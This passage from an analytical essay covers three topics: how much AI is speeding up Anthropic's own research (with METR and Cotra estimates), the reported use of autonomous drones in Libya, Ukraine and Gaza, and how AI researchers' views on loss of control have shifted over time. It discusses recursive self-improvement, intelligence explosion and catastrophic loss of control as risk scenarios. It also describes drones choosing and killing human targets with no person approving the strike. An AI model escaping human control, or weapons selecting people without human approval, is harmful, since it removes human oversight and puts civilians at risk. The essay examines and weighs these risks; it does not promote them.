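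Early in November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra compared METR's findings with the wording of the policy and thinks the company has already crossed it. The policy counts progress Anthropic expects as well as progress it has observed, so the company could meet the threshold partly on a forecast. METR's findings are therefore a better guide to how fast Anthropic is moving today.

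### How much labour it takes

Anthropic's pace of progress has only doubled, but its researchers must be getting much more than twice as much done. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains that models improve both because companies train them on more computers and because researchers find better methods. If each used to supply half the progress and only the methods sped up, those methods would have to advance three times as fast to double the overall pace.

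Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. In the simplest model, where labour L and experimental computing C matter equally, methods advance at a rate proportional to

√(L × C).

With the same computers, tripling that rate takes nine times the labour. Cotra thinks the true multiple is now about ten, because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve.

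People are poor judges of this. In an early-2025 experiment by METR, programmers thought that AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried a different method in July, starting from Anthropic's report that its contributors were producing eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, a standard economic formula gives

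√8 ≈ 2.8

times as much research per person. Kwa settled on about 2.5, since AI may write longer programs than the job needs, and people may ask it for programs they would never have bothered to write themselves. That is far below ten, but it leaves out any help with work other than coding, and it describes an earlier part of the year.

Kwa's analysis also shows how a bottleneck works. If a researcher spends half the week coding and half on other work, and each project needs both in fixed amounts, then an AI that wrote all the code instantly would let the researcher do at most twice as many projects. Kwa thinks research is more flexible than this, because Anthropic's code output rose eightfold, which such a strict limit would have prevented.

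### Computers as a bottleneck

O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, argues that faster programming mostly shifts the bottleneck to hardware. AI can write a test in hours instead of days, but running it still requires time on a computer cluster, electricity and clean data.

Computing may already explain part of what METR measured. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers suddenly get more done has a strong incentive to buy them more computers for experiments. METR had ruled out growth in the computing that trains the models, which is a different thing. Karthik Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula, in which progress in methods is proportional to

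L^0.55 × C^0.45.

If labour and experimental computing both double, progress doubles, and nearly half of the gain comes from the computers. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for the growth in computing brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50 percent. This is a good objection, but it reduces AI's share without removing it. The extra computers are also partly an effect of AI, because they became worth buying when there were more ideas to test.

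METR itself found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't see which ones METR considered or how thoroughly. The two views may also concern different periods. A company can keep adding computers for a year or two, and Kwa says computing power is tripling annually. But an explosion that left human intelligence far behind might need much more computing power than that growth would supply, and new chip factories take years to build.

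### A faster pace or an explosion

Machines now speed up the work of making better machines, which nobody had shown when Hayes answered Kruel. This happened earlier than Good's argument suggests. Good started from a machine that surpasses every person, but these machines still need people for the most important parts of the work. METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic in May for overlooking the possibility that AI might greatly accelerate research before it could do all of the research itself.

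Hayes's estimate of zero has not been refuted, because nobody has yet given a human-level machine five years to improve itself. But the lack of a demonstration can no longer support it. The anonymous expert's view has held up better. If Cotra is right, about ten times the labour has only doubled the pace, so adding researchers, human or artificial, does bring steeply diminishing returns.

One doubling does not reveal which row of the table Anthropic is in. If the pace stays at twice the old one, the company will make ten years' progress in five. That would matter a great deal, but it would not be an explosion. If the pace doubles every year, the next three years will bring

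2 + 4 + 8 = 14

years of progress at the old rate, with more to follow. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The word "if" is important there, because progress can also speed up once and then settle. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration that seems to coincide with the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A new technique could account for that without any machine improving itself.

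A second measurement in late 2027 would help. Ideas get harder to find, so AI would have to contribute more each year just to hold the pace at twice the old one, unless the company hired people or bought computers faster than before. A steady pace would therefore suggest that AI's growing contribution was roughly offsetting the growing difficulty. If the pace reached four times the old one while hiring and computing stayed on their previous trends, that would be evidence of compounding. METR used a similar threshold in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), which asked forecasters whether progress would become more than three times as fast once AI matched top human researchers.

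Both measurements would depend on the index. Hayes denied that intelligence can be measured on a linear scale, and an index of test scores does not measure intelligence in general. "Twice as fast" means twice as many points a year on tasks that somebody can specify and mark. A model could keep gaining points at that rate while improving only slowly at deciding which experiments are worth running, a skill an AI would need to take over the research.

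## What became of the predictions about autonomous weapons

Nobody can yet say whether machines will race ahead of their designers. The roboticists and analysts who argued about armed robots before 2013 left forecasts that are easier to test, because armies have since taken such robots to war. Five are specific enough to check:

- Noel Sharkey expected weapons to become autonomous piecemeal, with little warning.
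- He expected falling prices to spread military robots and start an arms race.
- Journalists reported him as saying that machines were about fifty years from being able to tell friend from foe.
- Ronald Arkin was convinced that robots would eventually behave better than soldiers.
- Several people expected the law to lag behind. Singer (2009), in *Military Robots and the Laws of War*, recalled that armies in the First World War dropped bombs from aircraft and fired chemical shells before anyone had agreed on rules for either.

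Arkin agreed with Sharkey about the first of these. In a lecture at the Naval Postgraduate School, he called autonomous systems insidious because they were "creeping up on us" through continuous improvements. Testing that forecast, or Arkin's own, requires knowing whether a person approved a particular attack, which is very hard to find out.

### Libya

In March 2020 forces loyal to Libya's UN-backed government broke out of Tripoli and routed the troops of Khalifa Haftar. A year later, investigators for the UN Security Council wrote in *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down the retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target. According to the panel, these weapons had been programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

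The panel did not state for certain that autonomous weapons had killed anyone, as the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out. Even if the drones could operate without a link to an operator, they may have had one during the attack. Many newspapers nonetheless took the panel's report to mean that robots had killed people on their own for the first time. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, still lists the attack among the first documented cases, and dates it to 2021, a year late.

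Rešlová's case study for law students, *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reprints the doubts of several experts. Jack McDonald of King's College London accepted that someone could use a Kargu-2 autonomously, but said "we don't necessarily know if it was". He also noted that howitzers and long-range missiles were firing in the same battle, which makes it hard to attribute a death to any one weapon.

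The manufacturer had advertised machine-learning software for attacking vehicles and people. After the UN panel's findings came out, the company denied that the drone had attacked autonomously (Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*). İsmail Demir, who ran Turkey's defence procurement agency, said that Turkey had the technology but that a person controlled the flight to the target (TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*). Both had an interest in denying an autonomous attack, and the panel's informants were anonymous. The Kargu-2's presence is well established, but it is still not established whether a person approved its attacks. Witnesses on the ground could not have told, because an autonomous drone looks just like any other (UNIDIR's *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*).

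The Kargu-2 may not have been the first case. In the 1980s Israel developed the Harpy, which circles for up to nine hours, searches for signals from air-defence radars and dives onto any it finds. No person chooses the radar, so the Harpy was an autonomous weapon long before Sharkey and Arkin began to argue. The Kargu-2 differed in that its software may have selected people as targets.

### Ukraine

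In Ukraine, AI has mostly automated parts of an attack. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes software that recognises targets, tracks them and steers a drone over the last stretch of its flight. These systems typically did not find, select and attack a target on their own. If a pilot chooses a vehicle on a screen and the software then flies the drone into it, a person has still decided to attack.

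Two reported cases go further. In June 2026 the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy described a test from about two years earlier (Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*). According to Small Wars Journal, ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they met, and reportedly killed two Russian soldiers. If the story is true, nobody approved the individual attacks. It depends on the word of Kokhanovskyy, who builds such drones and wants Ukraine to relax its rule against letting them make the final choice of a human target.

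The evidence for the second case is far better than it was for Libya. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three Ukrainians, and experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused with no human in the loop (Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026), citing the *New York Times*). Ukrainian investigators recovered a small Nvidia computer from the wreckage. Its object-recognition software was unencrypted, so they could read what it looked for (Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026)). The conclusion that nobody approved the attack is well supported, but it is still an inference, because the investigators belong to one side in the war and the code is better evidence of what the drone could do than of what its operator did that day.

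Ukrainian reports from this autumn differ on how much drones still depend on their operators. In September the news agency UNN wrote that AI could not yet fully replace the operator. In October Martyshchenko, writing for Radio Svoboda, quoted a description of software that spots a target from a kilometre away, possibly before the pilot has seen it. Both reports may be true, but of different drones. A pilot who confirms a target found only by the software still approves the attack, but knows less about the target than a pilot who found it himself.

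### Gaza

The best-known Israeli systems in Gaza propose targets, and a person gives the order to attack. *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (2026), a strongly critical paper, quotes a finding that four digital tools used by the Israeli military depend on "faulty data and inexact approximations". It also cites an April 2024 *Guardian* article about the use of AI to identify 37,000 Hamas targets. The Israeli military has said that such systems only assist analysts, who must check each target themselves.

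Both sides agree that software helped and that people gave the orders, but they disagree about how good the data was and how carefully anyone checked it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that operators under battlefield stress may have only seconds to verify a suggestion, and that studies of similar situations find that people trust the machine uncritically. It also mentions AI-guided drone swarms in Gaza, but not who approved their attacks.

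Under the strict definition, a weapon is not autonomous if an officer has to press a button. If the officer presses it every time, the practical difference is small. Before 2013, the debate was mostly about whether people would stay in the loop, and less about what they would do in that role.

### Step by step, and cheaply

Sharkey was right that autonomy would come piecemeal. Software first took over the last stretch of a weapon's flight, then target recognition, and in a few reported cases the choice of whom to attack. He was also right about the lack of warning. The public learned of the Libyan attack about a year late and of the test near Bakhmut about two years late.

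Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, worried that arming an autonomous robot would be "a relatively simple add-on". In Ukraine the reverse has happened, with autonomy added to drones already built to carry explosives. One company, The Fourth Law, sells a guidance module for these drones for $50 to $100 (The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*).

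That price also bears out his second forecast. In 2009 a Predator cost $4.5 million, and even the MARCbot, a toy-like robot that soldiers loaded with mines, cost $5,000. Singer counted 43 countries with military robotics programmes in early 2009, and by 2012 Sharkey reported that more than fifty had the technology or were developing it. An American general predicted in 2008 that future wars might involve tens of thousands of drones, and the war in Ukraine has involved many more than that. Export controls did little to stop the technology from spreading, since resellers sell Nvidia's minicomputer in Russia even though Nvidia does not.

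The arms race has followed Sharkey's logic. He asked what would stop a country in danger of losing a war from using whatever gave its enemy an advantage. Ukraine has a rule against fully autonomous attacks on people, but this summer its officials were discussing with defence companies how to loosen it.

### The fifty years

According to TechRadar's *Robotics Prof issues warning on military bots*, Sharkey told a meeting in London that a killer robot able to tell friend from foe was "at least 50 years away". Nathan gives a similar account in *The art of war*. If these reports are accurate, his forecast runs until nearly 2060.

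His own wording in 2012 was more careful. He thought machines might gain some limited ability to discriminate "in certain narrowly constrained circumstances within the next fifty years". He also suspected that human-level discrimination, with common sense and an understanding of the battlefield, might be impossible to compute. In a footnote he allowed that some unforeseen event might change his mind, and AlexNet won the ImageNet image-recognition contest that same year.

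The limited ability arrived earlier than predicted. Cheap drones can now recognise a vehicle or a person, and large AI models can recognise a funeral in a photograph, which was one of Sharkey's hard cases. His claim that sensors might reveal that something was a human but "could not tell us much else" is out of date. However, those models usually run in data centres, and recognising a burial in a clear photograph is easier than working out what a group of people intend when some of them may be trying to fool the camera.

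How reliable a machine needs to be depends on where it is. Take a program that is right 99 percent of the time, about fighters and civilians alike. In a town of 1,000 people with 20 fighters, it would flag nearly all the fighters and

0.01 × 980 ≈ 10

civilians, so about one in three of the people it flagged would be a civilian. On a stretch of front that every civilian has left, the same program could not make that mistake. A drone that works well in a trench war in Ukraine might therefore be a disaster in a city full of civilians. This supports the position that Sharkey and Arkin had both more or less reached by 2013, that counterinsurgency is the hardest place to use such machines.

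The stronger of Sharkey's two forecasts is still unresolved. No army has shown that its weapons can tell civilians from combatants as well as a soldier can, but general progress in AI has been too fast for anyone to be confident that this will take until 2060.

### Whether robots behave better than soldiers

In *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how*, Arkin (2020) kept his earlier standard that robots must be better than soldiers at sparing noncombatants. He wanted autonomous weapons banned if they could not meet that standard, and said more research was needed to find out whether they could.

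None of the accounts of Libya, Ukraine or Gaza compares civilian deaths from attacks in which a machine chose the target with deaths from similar attacks in which a person did. Arkin's central claim and its opposite therefore both remain untested in the field.

The available figures measure how often drones hit their targets, not how often those targets are civilians. CSIS found that automatic guidance raised the hit rate of small Ukrainian drones from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, so that one or two drones could do what had taken eight or nine. This is a large military gain, but the hit rate counts a strike on a civilian as a success if the civilian was the target. Suppose one in 25 targets is really a civilian. A hundred drones would strike 0.6 civilians on average at a 15 percent hit rate and 3 at a 75 percent hit rate, but civilians would make up 4 percent of those hit in both cases.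 Better guidance should reduce the harm from drones that miss, but only a better choice of targets would change the proportion of civilians among those hit.

In 2012, Sharkey made a related distinction between an easy and a hard problem of proportionality. The easy problem is choosing the weapon and aim that do the least damage. In his example, software might reduce the number of children killed in a strike near a school from 200 to 50. The hard problem is deciding whether to strike at all. The progress that has been measured is on the easy problem.

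The closest thing to evidence for Arkin's view is older and concerns remotely piloted aircraft. Marc Garlasco of Human Rights Watch told Singer that Israeli drones over Lebanon in 2006 could watch a possible target for minutes or hours before striking, while jets had only seconds. That fits Arkin's argument that a machine with no life to lose can wait before firing, although in this case a human operator was still the one waiting.

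The test near Bakhmut, if it happened as described, poses a problem for Arkin's argument. He listed the kinds of thinking that lead people to kill civilians, including recklessness, or "shooting anything that moves", and wrote that they were alien to AI. The ten quadcopters were not reckless themselves, but their instructions amounted to the same thing. An attack drone can hold its fire, as Arkin said, but only if somebody programs it to.

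A proper test would compare attacks with and without a person's approval in the same area and against similar targets. Simple totals would understate the danger to civilians from attacks without approval. Commanders have most reason to let a drone attack without approval where jamming cuts the radio link, which is often close to the front, where few civilians are left.

### Thirteen years of talks

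The law did lag, though governments had begun talks in Geneva by 2014. They hold these talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already bans blinding lasers. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed that governments prohibit autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people, and restrict the rest, for instance to military objects in places without civilians. It believed this matched what armies were already doing, so a rule adopted then would mostly have left their practice unchanged. If the reports from Ukraine are right, at least one army now uses autonomous weapons in ways the rule would forbid.

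The latest conference ended on 21 November 2026, and news reports differed on the outcome. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) called it an agreement, while Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), relaying the *Guardian*, called it a collapse. Both descriptions are fair. More than 100 countries had wanted a new law, and seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had pushed for governments to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, and Russia objected through an all-night session. Bot Mutiny had reported before the conference that the United States was also seeking to block binding rules.

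Government delegates settled for a mandate to draft rules on autonomous weapons "by consensus", without deciding whether the rules will be legally binding. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* that the talks will run until 2028.

In 2012 Sharkey had suggested another route, in which a coalition of campaigning organisations would bring about a treaty, as coalitions had for landmines and cluster bombs. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of both those treaties, but he thought there had been little substantial use of the weapons since. A treaty on autonomous weapons might work similarly without the countries that build most of them. It would be riskier, because a guidance module is much easier to hide than a minefield.

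### American policy

The Pentagon revised its directive on autonomy in weapons in January 2023. The directive still requires "appropriate" human judgment without specifying how much, and it does not ban autonomous weapons outright. Later that year the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap unmanned craft, and in November the Associated Press reported that it might speed up decisions on lethal autonomy (Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*).

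On 30 September 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the services' scattered drone efforts. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November, nine days after the Geneva talks ended, that sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating. The new command needs authority from Congress, but according to the memo, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if the legislation does not come.

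Arkin used to cite the medieval ban on the crossbow as an example of a ban that failed. Hegseth named the team that is setting up the command "Project Agincourt", after the battle that English longbows won in 1415. His point was that cheap weapons can beat expensive ones, and the command's mission is also mostly to build unmanned equipment quickly and cheaply. "Autonomous" in its name may mean only that a drone can fly itself. The plan shows how far such machines have spread, but it does not show that the United States has stopped requiring a person to approve an attack.

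### Why these forecasts were easier

Sharkey's best predictions required very little knowledge of future AI. The Predator already carried missiles, the Harpy already chose which radars to attack, and American planners had published what they wanted next. He only had to assume that armies would pursue their stated aims and that electronics would keep getting cheaper. Dates were harder to predict, and the American armed forces missed Congress's targets of making a third of long-range strike aircraft unmanned by 2010 and a third of ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. Anyone forecasting a loss of control, by contrast, had to predict the behaviour of machines that nobody knew how to build.

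The predictions about autonomous weapons are also easier to check than those about a catastrophic loss of control. A war contains thousands of strikes, so later cases may resolve what an unclear one, such as Libya, leaves open. Six years after Libya, investigators in Ukraine could read the code. A catastrophic loss of control would happen once, if at all, and the fact that it hasn't happened yet is little evidence that it won't.

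But only the forecasts about what armies and governments would do have this advantage. Two forecasts that depended on how well a machine can judge people are still unsettled: Sharkey's fifty-year estimate and Arkin's prediction of robots that behave better than human soldiers. Arkin's could be tested soon. Attack drones usually film their targets until impact, so it may already be possible to compare them with soldiers, but the armies that hold the recordings have little reason to release those that show mistakes.

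## Why the profession was confident, and who changed their mind

Unlike Sharkey with his forecasts, the AAAI panel gave almost no argument for its reassurance. Critics have therefore tried to explain the profession's confidence by its history, its funding and the kind of people who were warning about AI.

Those circumstances matter more for some opinions than for others. Pat Hayes gave a reason for thinking that machines would have no ambition, and anyone can check it without knowing who paid his salary. But the panel asked the public to rely on "the overall comfort of scientists", and no one can judge whether to do that without knowing where the comfort came from.

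### Old promises and outside alarms

After the failures of the 1980s, AI researchers had good evidence that progress is slower than enthusiasts expect. They had also learned to protect their reputations. A researcher who warned that machines might escape control was also predicting that machines would become very powerful, which sounded like the boasts that had embarrassed the field. Researchers therefore had reason to keep quiet whether or not the danger was real.

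Because of this history, researchers didn't expect a dangerous machine soon. They also doubted that people could lose control of one, but the history doesn't explain that doubt, because AI's failures up to 2009 had nothing to do with controlling machines that were too capable.

The people giving the warnings also put researchers off. Selman recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI, and Horvitz and Selman complained that forecasts of both utopia and catastrophe frightened people. In his 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell blamed "tribalism", an instinct to "circle the wagons" when AI seems to be under attack. He found the reaction odd, because anyone who says superintelligent machines are possible is predicting that AI will succeed.

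Some of the warnings came from specialists, whom it is sensible to trust over film-makers at first. Minsky had given one, and since 2003 Russell and Norvig's textbook had listed the end of the human race among the possible results of success in AI. If researchers had objected mainly to hearing the warning from outsiders, the textbook should have made more difference than it did.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on AI safety, questions whether AI researchers were the right specialists to judge long-term risk. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), he remarks that an expert on cement may know nothing about where to put a building's emergency exits. His point about narrow expertise is fair, but architects can learn from real fires. In 2009 nobody had comparable experience with machines smarter than people, so the panel had no proven experts to defer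 to.

### Funding and public trust

Yampolskiy also suspects a conflict of interest, because AI researchers' salaries, grants and reputations depend on being free to develop AI. He reports that after the publication of a paper on how someone might deliberately build a malevolent AI, senior researchers who were worried about its effect on AI research funding contacted the people who wrote it.

Horvitz openly expressed a similar worry in his 2014 memo, asking whether anxiety about losing control, which some people considered "premature or erroneous", might slow or shut down important research. He wrote that patients were dying because hospitals were slow to adopt AI methods that already worked. He thought such delays would probably continue to outweigh the concerns some people had voiced about AI. This is a serious argument about the harm public fear might do, but it has no bearing on whether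 the fear is justified.

Those who warn of danger face the same accusation. Critics of AI Impacts, which runs the largest surveys of AI researchers, point out that it has received money from backers of effective altruism, a movement in which many people regard AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Yampolskiy's speciality would matter less if AI were harmless. Since both sides have something to gain, we can't tell from their motives which is right.

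### Why researchers refused to answer Kruel

The eleven anonymous replies that Alexander Kruel published are some of the best evidence of why researchers stayed out of the argument. Three people said the subject was outside their expertise or that they avoided speculating. Four objected to the questions. One of the four thought comments in an email interview were "too hard to qualify", and another said they would have to write "a little essay" to explain what they really believed.

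Of the other four, one worked for a company whose policies forbade such interviews, one did not feel comfortable answering in public, and one simply declined. The last thought speculating about AI was a waste of time because the field was at an impasse.

Nobody mentioned funding or the reputation of AI, although people seldom admit such motives to a stranger. Kruel's email, which Gyrodiot reproduces, described "an informal interview for a community blog", and a busy professor could ignore that without having any view on existential risk. Only the person who saw an impasse came close to saying there was nothing to fear. The rest seem to have been unwilling to speculate beyond what they knew, and an outsider could easily have mistaken their silence for confidence.

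### When ignoring a claim is good science

Scientists can't investigate every alarming idea, so they look for questions clear enough to answer. In 2009 the intelligence explosion had no agreed definition, no accepted model and no machine to test it on. A young researcher who gave up speech recognition to study it might have had nothing to show after five years. Some of the panellists wanted to start with a better definition, as new sciences usually do.

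But this defence justifies saying nothing about the risk, rather than reassuring people about it, because a claim that is too vague to investigate is also too vague to call unlikely. The roboticist who declined to answer Kruel kept to that rule, but the panel offered reassurance anyway.

### Machines begin to see and hear

About five years after Asilomar, Selman noticed a "change in sentiment among a good fraction of AI researchers". He gave several reasons, including much larger commercial investment, but the main one was that machine perception was "starting to work (finally!)" after more than fifty years.

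His explanation shows why success at a single task changed expectations of the whole field. Researchers had developed methods for reasoning, planning and decision-making assuming that something else would "somehow" supply a description of the world, but in practice nothing could. Even Stanley, the car that won the desert race in 2005, drove "blind" in Selman's view. Once computers could recognise what was in front of them, engineers could start using decades of older methods in real surroundings.

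Selman still saw large gaps. He borrowed an example from Oren Etzioni: "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of Styrofoam." A person knows at once that the table was Styrofoam, but Selman did not know whether machines would acquire the common sense to work that out. Language models now do this routinely.

The researchers Selman described had changed their minds because AI was advancing faster, which suggests that slow progress had been a large part of their earlier confidence. None of the reasons Selman gave concerned what a machine would want or whether people could stop it, although Omohundro's argument on those points had been available since 2008.

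AI researchers also began to discuss the subject with outsiders. According to MIRI, Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute took part in the discussion that Russell organised at the 2013 conference, along with Bryson, Thrun and Henry Kautz, a former president of AAAI.

In 2014 Horvitz persuaded Stanford University to host the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), in which a new panel of experts reports every five years. He thought the questions from 2009 were too large for a single meeting. He included loss of control among the study's suggested topics and asked, "Are such dystopic outcomes possible?" He took a more open position than the 2009 panel had, hoping that research would either rule out such outcomes or find ways to make them less likely.

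### Two open letters

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new organisation concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". More than 8,000 people signed it, including Horvitz, Selman and Thomas Dietterich, who had all been on the 2009 panel, and Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three pioneers of deep learning.

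In the research agenda that went with the letter, Russell and colleagues presented their work as a continuation of the AAAI panel's. They argued that a "non-negligible" chance of AI surpassing people at most intellectual tasks in the foreseeable future was enough to justify the research. They compared it to home insurance, which is worth buying even though most houses never burn down. They also asked familiar engineering questions about whether the designers had built the system correctly, whether they had built the right system, and, if not, whether they could still fix it once it was running.

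A researcher could sign this and still agree with the panel. Someone who thought a catastrophe had a 1 percent chance might have called that a "low likelihood" in 2009 and reassured the public, then decided in 2015 that 1 percent was enough to justify some research. The signatures are therefore good evidence that researchers had come to accept safety as a subject, but weak evidence that they thought a catastrophe had become more likely.

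The second letter, in July 2015, called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed it, including Horvitz and two more of the 2009 panellists, Barbara Grosz and Tom Mitchell. Selman had thought the field could agree on banning lethal autonomous drones, and he was largely right. Signing the letter did not require any opinion about superintelligence. The signatories warned that such weapons would be cheap and would spread, and that a public backlash might deprive society of the benefits of AI. Concern about the public's reaction, which had accompanied reassurance in 2009, was now a reason to raise an alarm.

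### Superhuman robots and Etzioni's survey

Peter Stone chaired the first AI100 panel, which published its findings in 2016. He and at least four of the 16 other members had been at Asilomar. The panel wrote that, unlike in the movies, there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible", but it gave no argument that such a race was probably impossible.

Russell believed that this was the first time serious AI researchers had publicly called human-level or superhuman AI impossible. He compared them to cancer specialists who announce that they have always known there will never be a cure. The comparison may be a little unfair, because the sentence is about robots like those in films, and its writers might have accepted the possibility of superhuman software that had no body and belonged to no "race". But they wrote it in the year that a program beat one of the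 world's best Go players, when machines could already recognize images and speech. Faster progress had evidently not persuaded everyone. Russell saw the denial as a defensive reaction to outside alarm, so his explanation may account for part of what Selman's leaves out.

Etzioni was one of Stone's colleagues on that panel. In 1994 he and Weld had called for safe agents, and AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists him among the 2009 panellists. In March 2016 he asked one question of 193 AAAI Fellows, members the society has honoured for their research. He quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when we would achieve it. Eighty of the Fellows replied.

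| Answer | Share | Number of Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni regarded anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon. He combined the last two groups, got 92.5 percent, and concluded that the experts did not consider superintelligent AI a threat to humanity.

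In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and Russell objected that Etzioni had not asked about a threat. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" but was still worried. They pointed out that when Bostrom asked AI's most-cited researchers about danger directly, more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Dafoe and Russell also suggested that Etzioni could just as well have reported that 75 percent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable.

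Dafoe and Russell were right about the main point. Etzioni's question also didn't measure how uncertain the Fellows were. If each of them had given superintelligence a 30 percent chance of arriving by 2041, they would all still have chosen "more than 25 years" as the most likely answer, and the results wouldn't have shown that 30 percent chance. Still, Etzioni had surveyed a well-defined group of distinguished researchers, and none of them expected superintelligence within ten years, which was useful evidence against claims that it was about to arrive.

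In his reply, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work and left the remaining differences to be settled over time.

### The extinction statement

In May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Russell, Hinton, Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Shane Legg, who had given Kruel his alarming answer twelve years earlier.

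Hinton told the *New York Times* that month why he had changed his mind. He had thought machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away", and he no longer did. Like the researchers Selman described, he first changed his estimate of when such machines would arrive.

Bengio had also come to take the danger much more seriously. Soon after the statement, he recommended in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that people not try to guess the chance of a catastrophe directly. He had found it more useful to ask himself about a series of better-defined events that could lead to one. This makes a disagreement easier to locate, since two people with very different overall estimates may find that they disagree about only one of the events.

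LeCun, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. Russell quotes him as saying that machines will not have destructive emotions "unless we build these emotions into them", which was also Hayes's argument. LeCun, Hinton and Bengio knew neural networks equally well, so their expertise did not settle the question.

### Dietterich's objection to the surveys

A 2023 survey by AI Impacts is better evidence of what ordinary researchers think than a one-sentence statement with famous signatories. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences and in journals, and 2,778 took part. Half of them put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 5 percent or more.

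Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, read the survey questions and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that people will eventually build a machine that outperforms humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He also doubted that most people who answer such surveys do a careful risk analysis first, and he wanted funding for research to assess each risk and benefit properly.

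His point about assumptions is sound. If someone thinks there is a 40 percent chance that such a machine will ever exist, and a 10 percent chance of disaster if it does, the overall risk is

0.4 × 0.1 = 4%.

A headline that gave only the 10 percent would exaggerate that person's concern. Kruel's original question had the same form.

Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the survey that Katja Grace led, and later regretted it because the questions did not specify how AI was supposed to kill everyone. Margaret Mitchell, a specialist in AI ethics, ignored her invitation and suspected that junior researchers were more likely to reply. Grace answered that it matters whether most researchers are concerned about the risk, and that there should be at least one survey to find out.

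The low response rate is a bigger problem than the wording. If everyone who did not take part would have given a figure below 5 percent, then among all those invited the share giving 5 percent or more would be only

½ × 2,778 ÷ 20,000 ≈ 7%.

If they would all have given 5 percent or more, the figure would be 93 percent. The true figure is probably far from both extremes, but the survey alone can't show where it lies. It does show that well over a thousand published researchers were less comfortable than the AAAI panel had said scientists were.

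### Where the 2009 panellists stand

Horvitz's public position has changed more than most. In 2009 he helped tell the public not to dwell on disastrous outcomes from AI. In January 2015 he told the BBC that he "fundamentally" did not think people would lose control of certain kinds of intelligence, because researchers would be proactive about how they deployed AI. In April 2023 he and other current and former AAAI leaders signed a letter about more familiar problems, such as errors, bias, privacy and jobs. The following month he signed the extinction statement. He may not have raised his estimate of the risk much, since a person can think a disaster unlikely and still want to prioritize preventing it.

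Andrew Ng's view has changed least. In 2015 he compared worrying about superintelligent machines to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied that a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe when they got there. When the extinction statement came out, Ng said the threats he had in mind were pandemics, climate change and asteroids, and that AI would help deal with them. Several of Kruel's respondents had ranked the dangers similarly.

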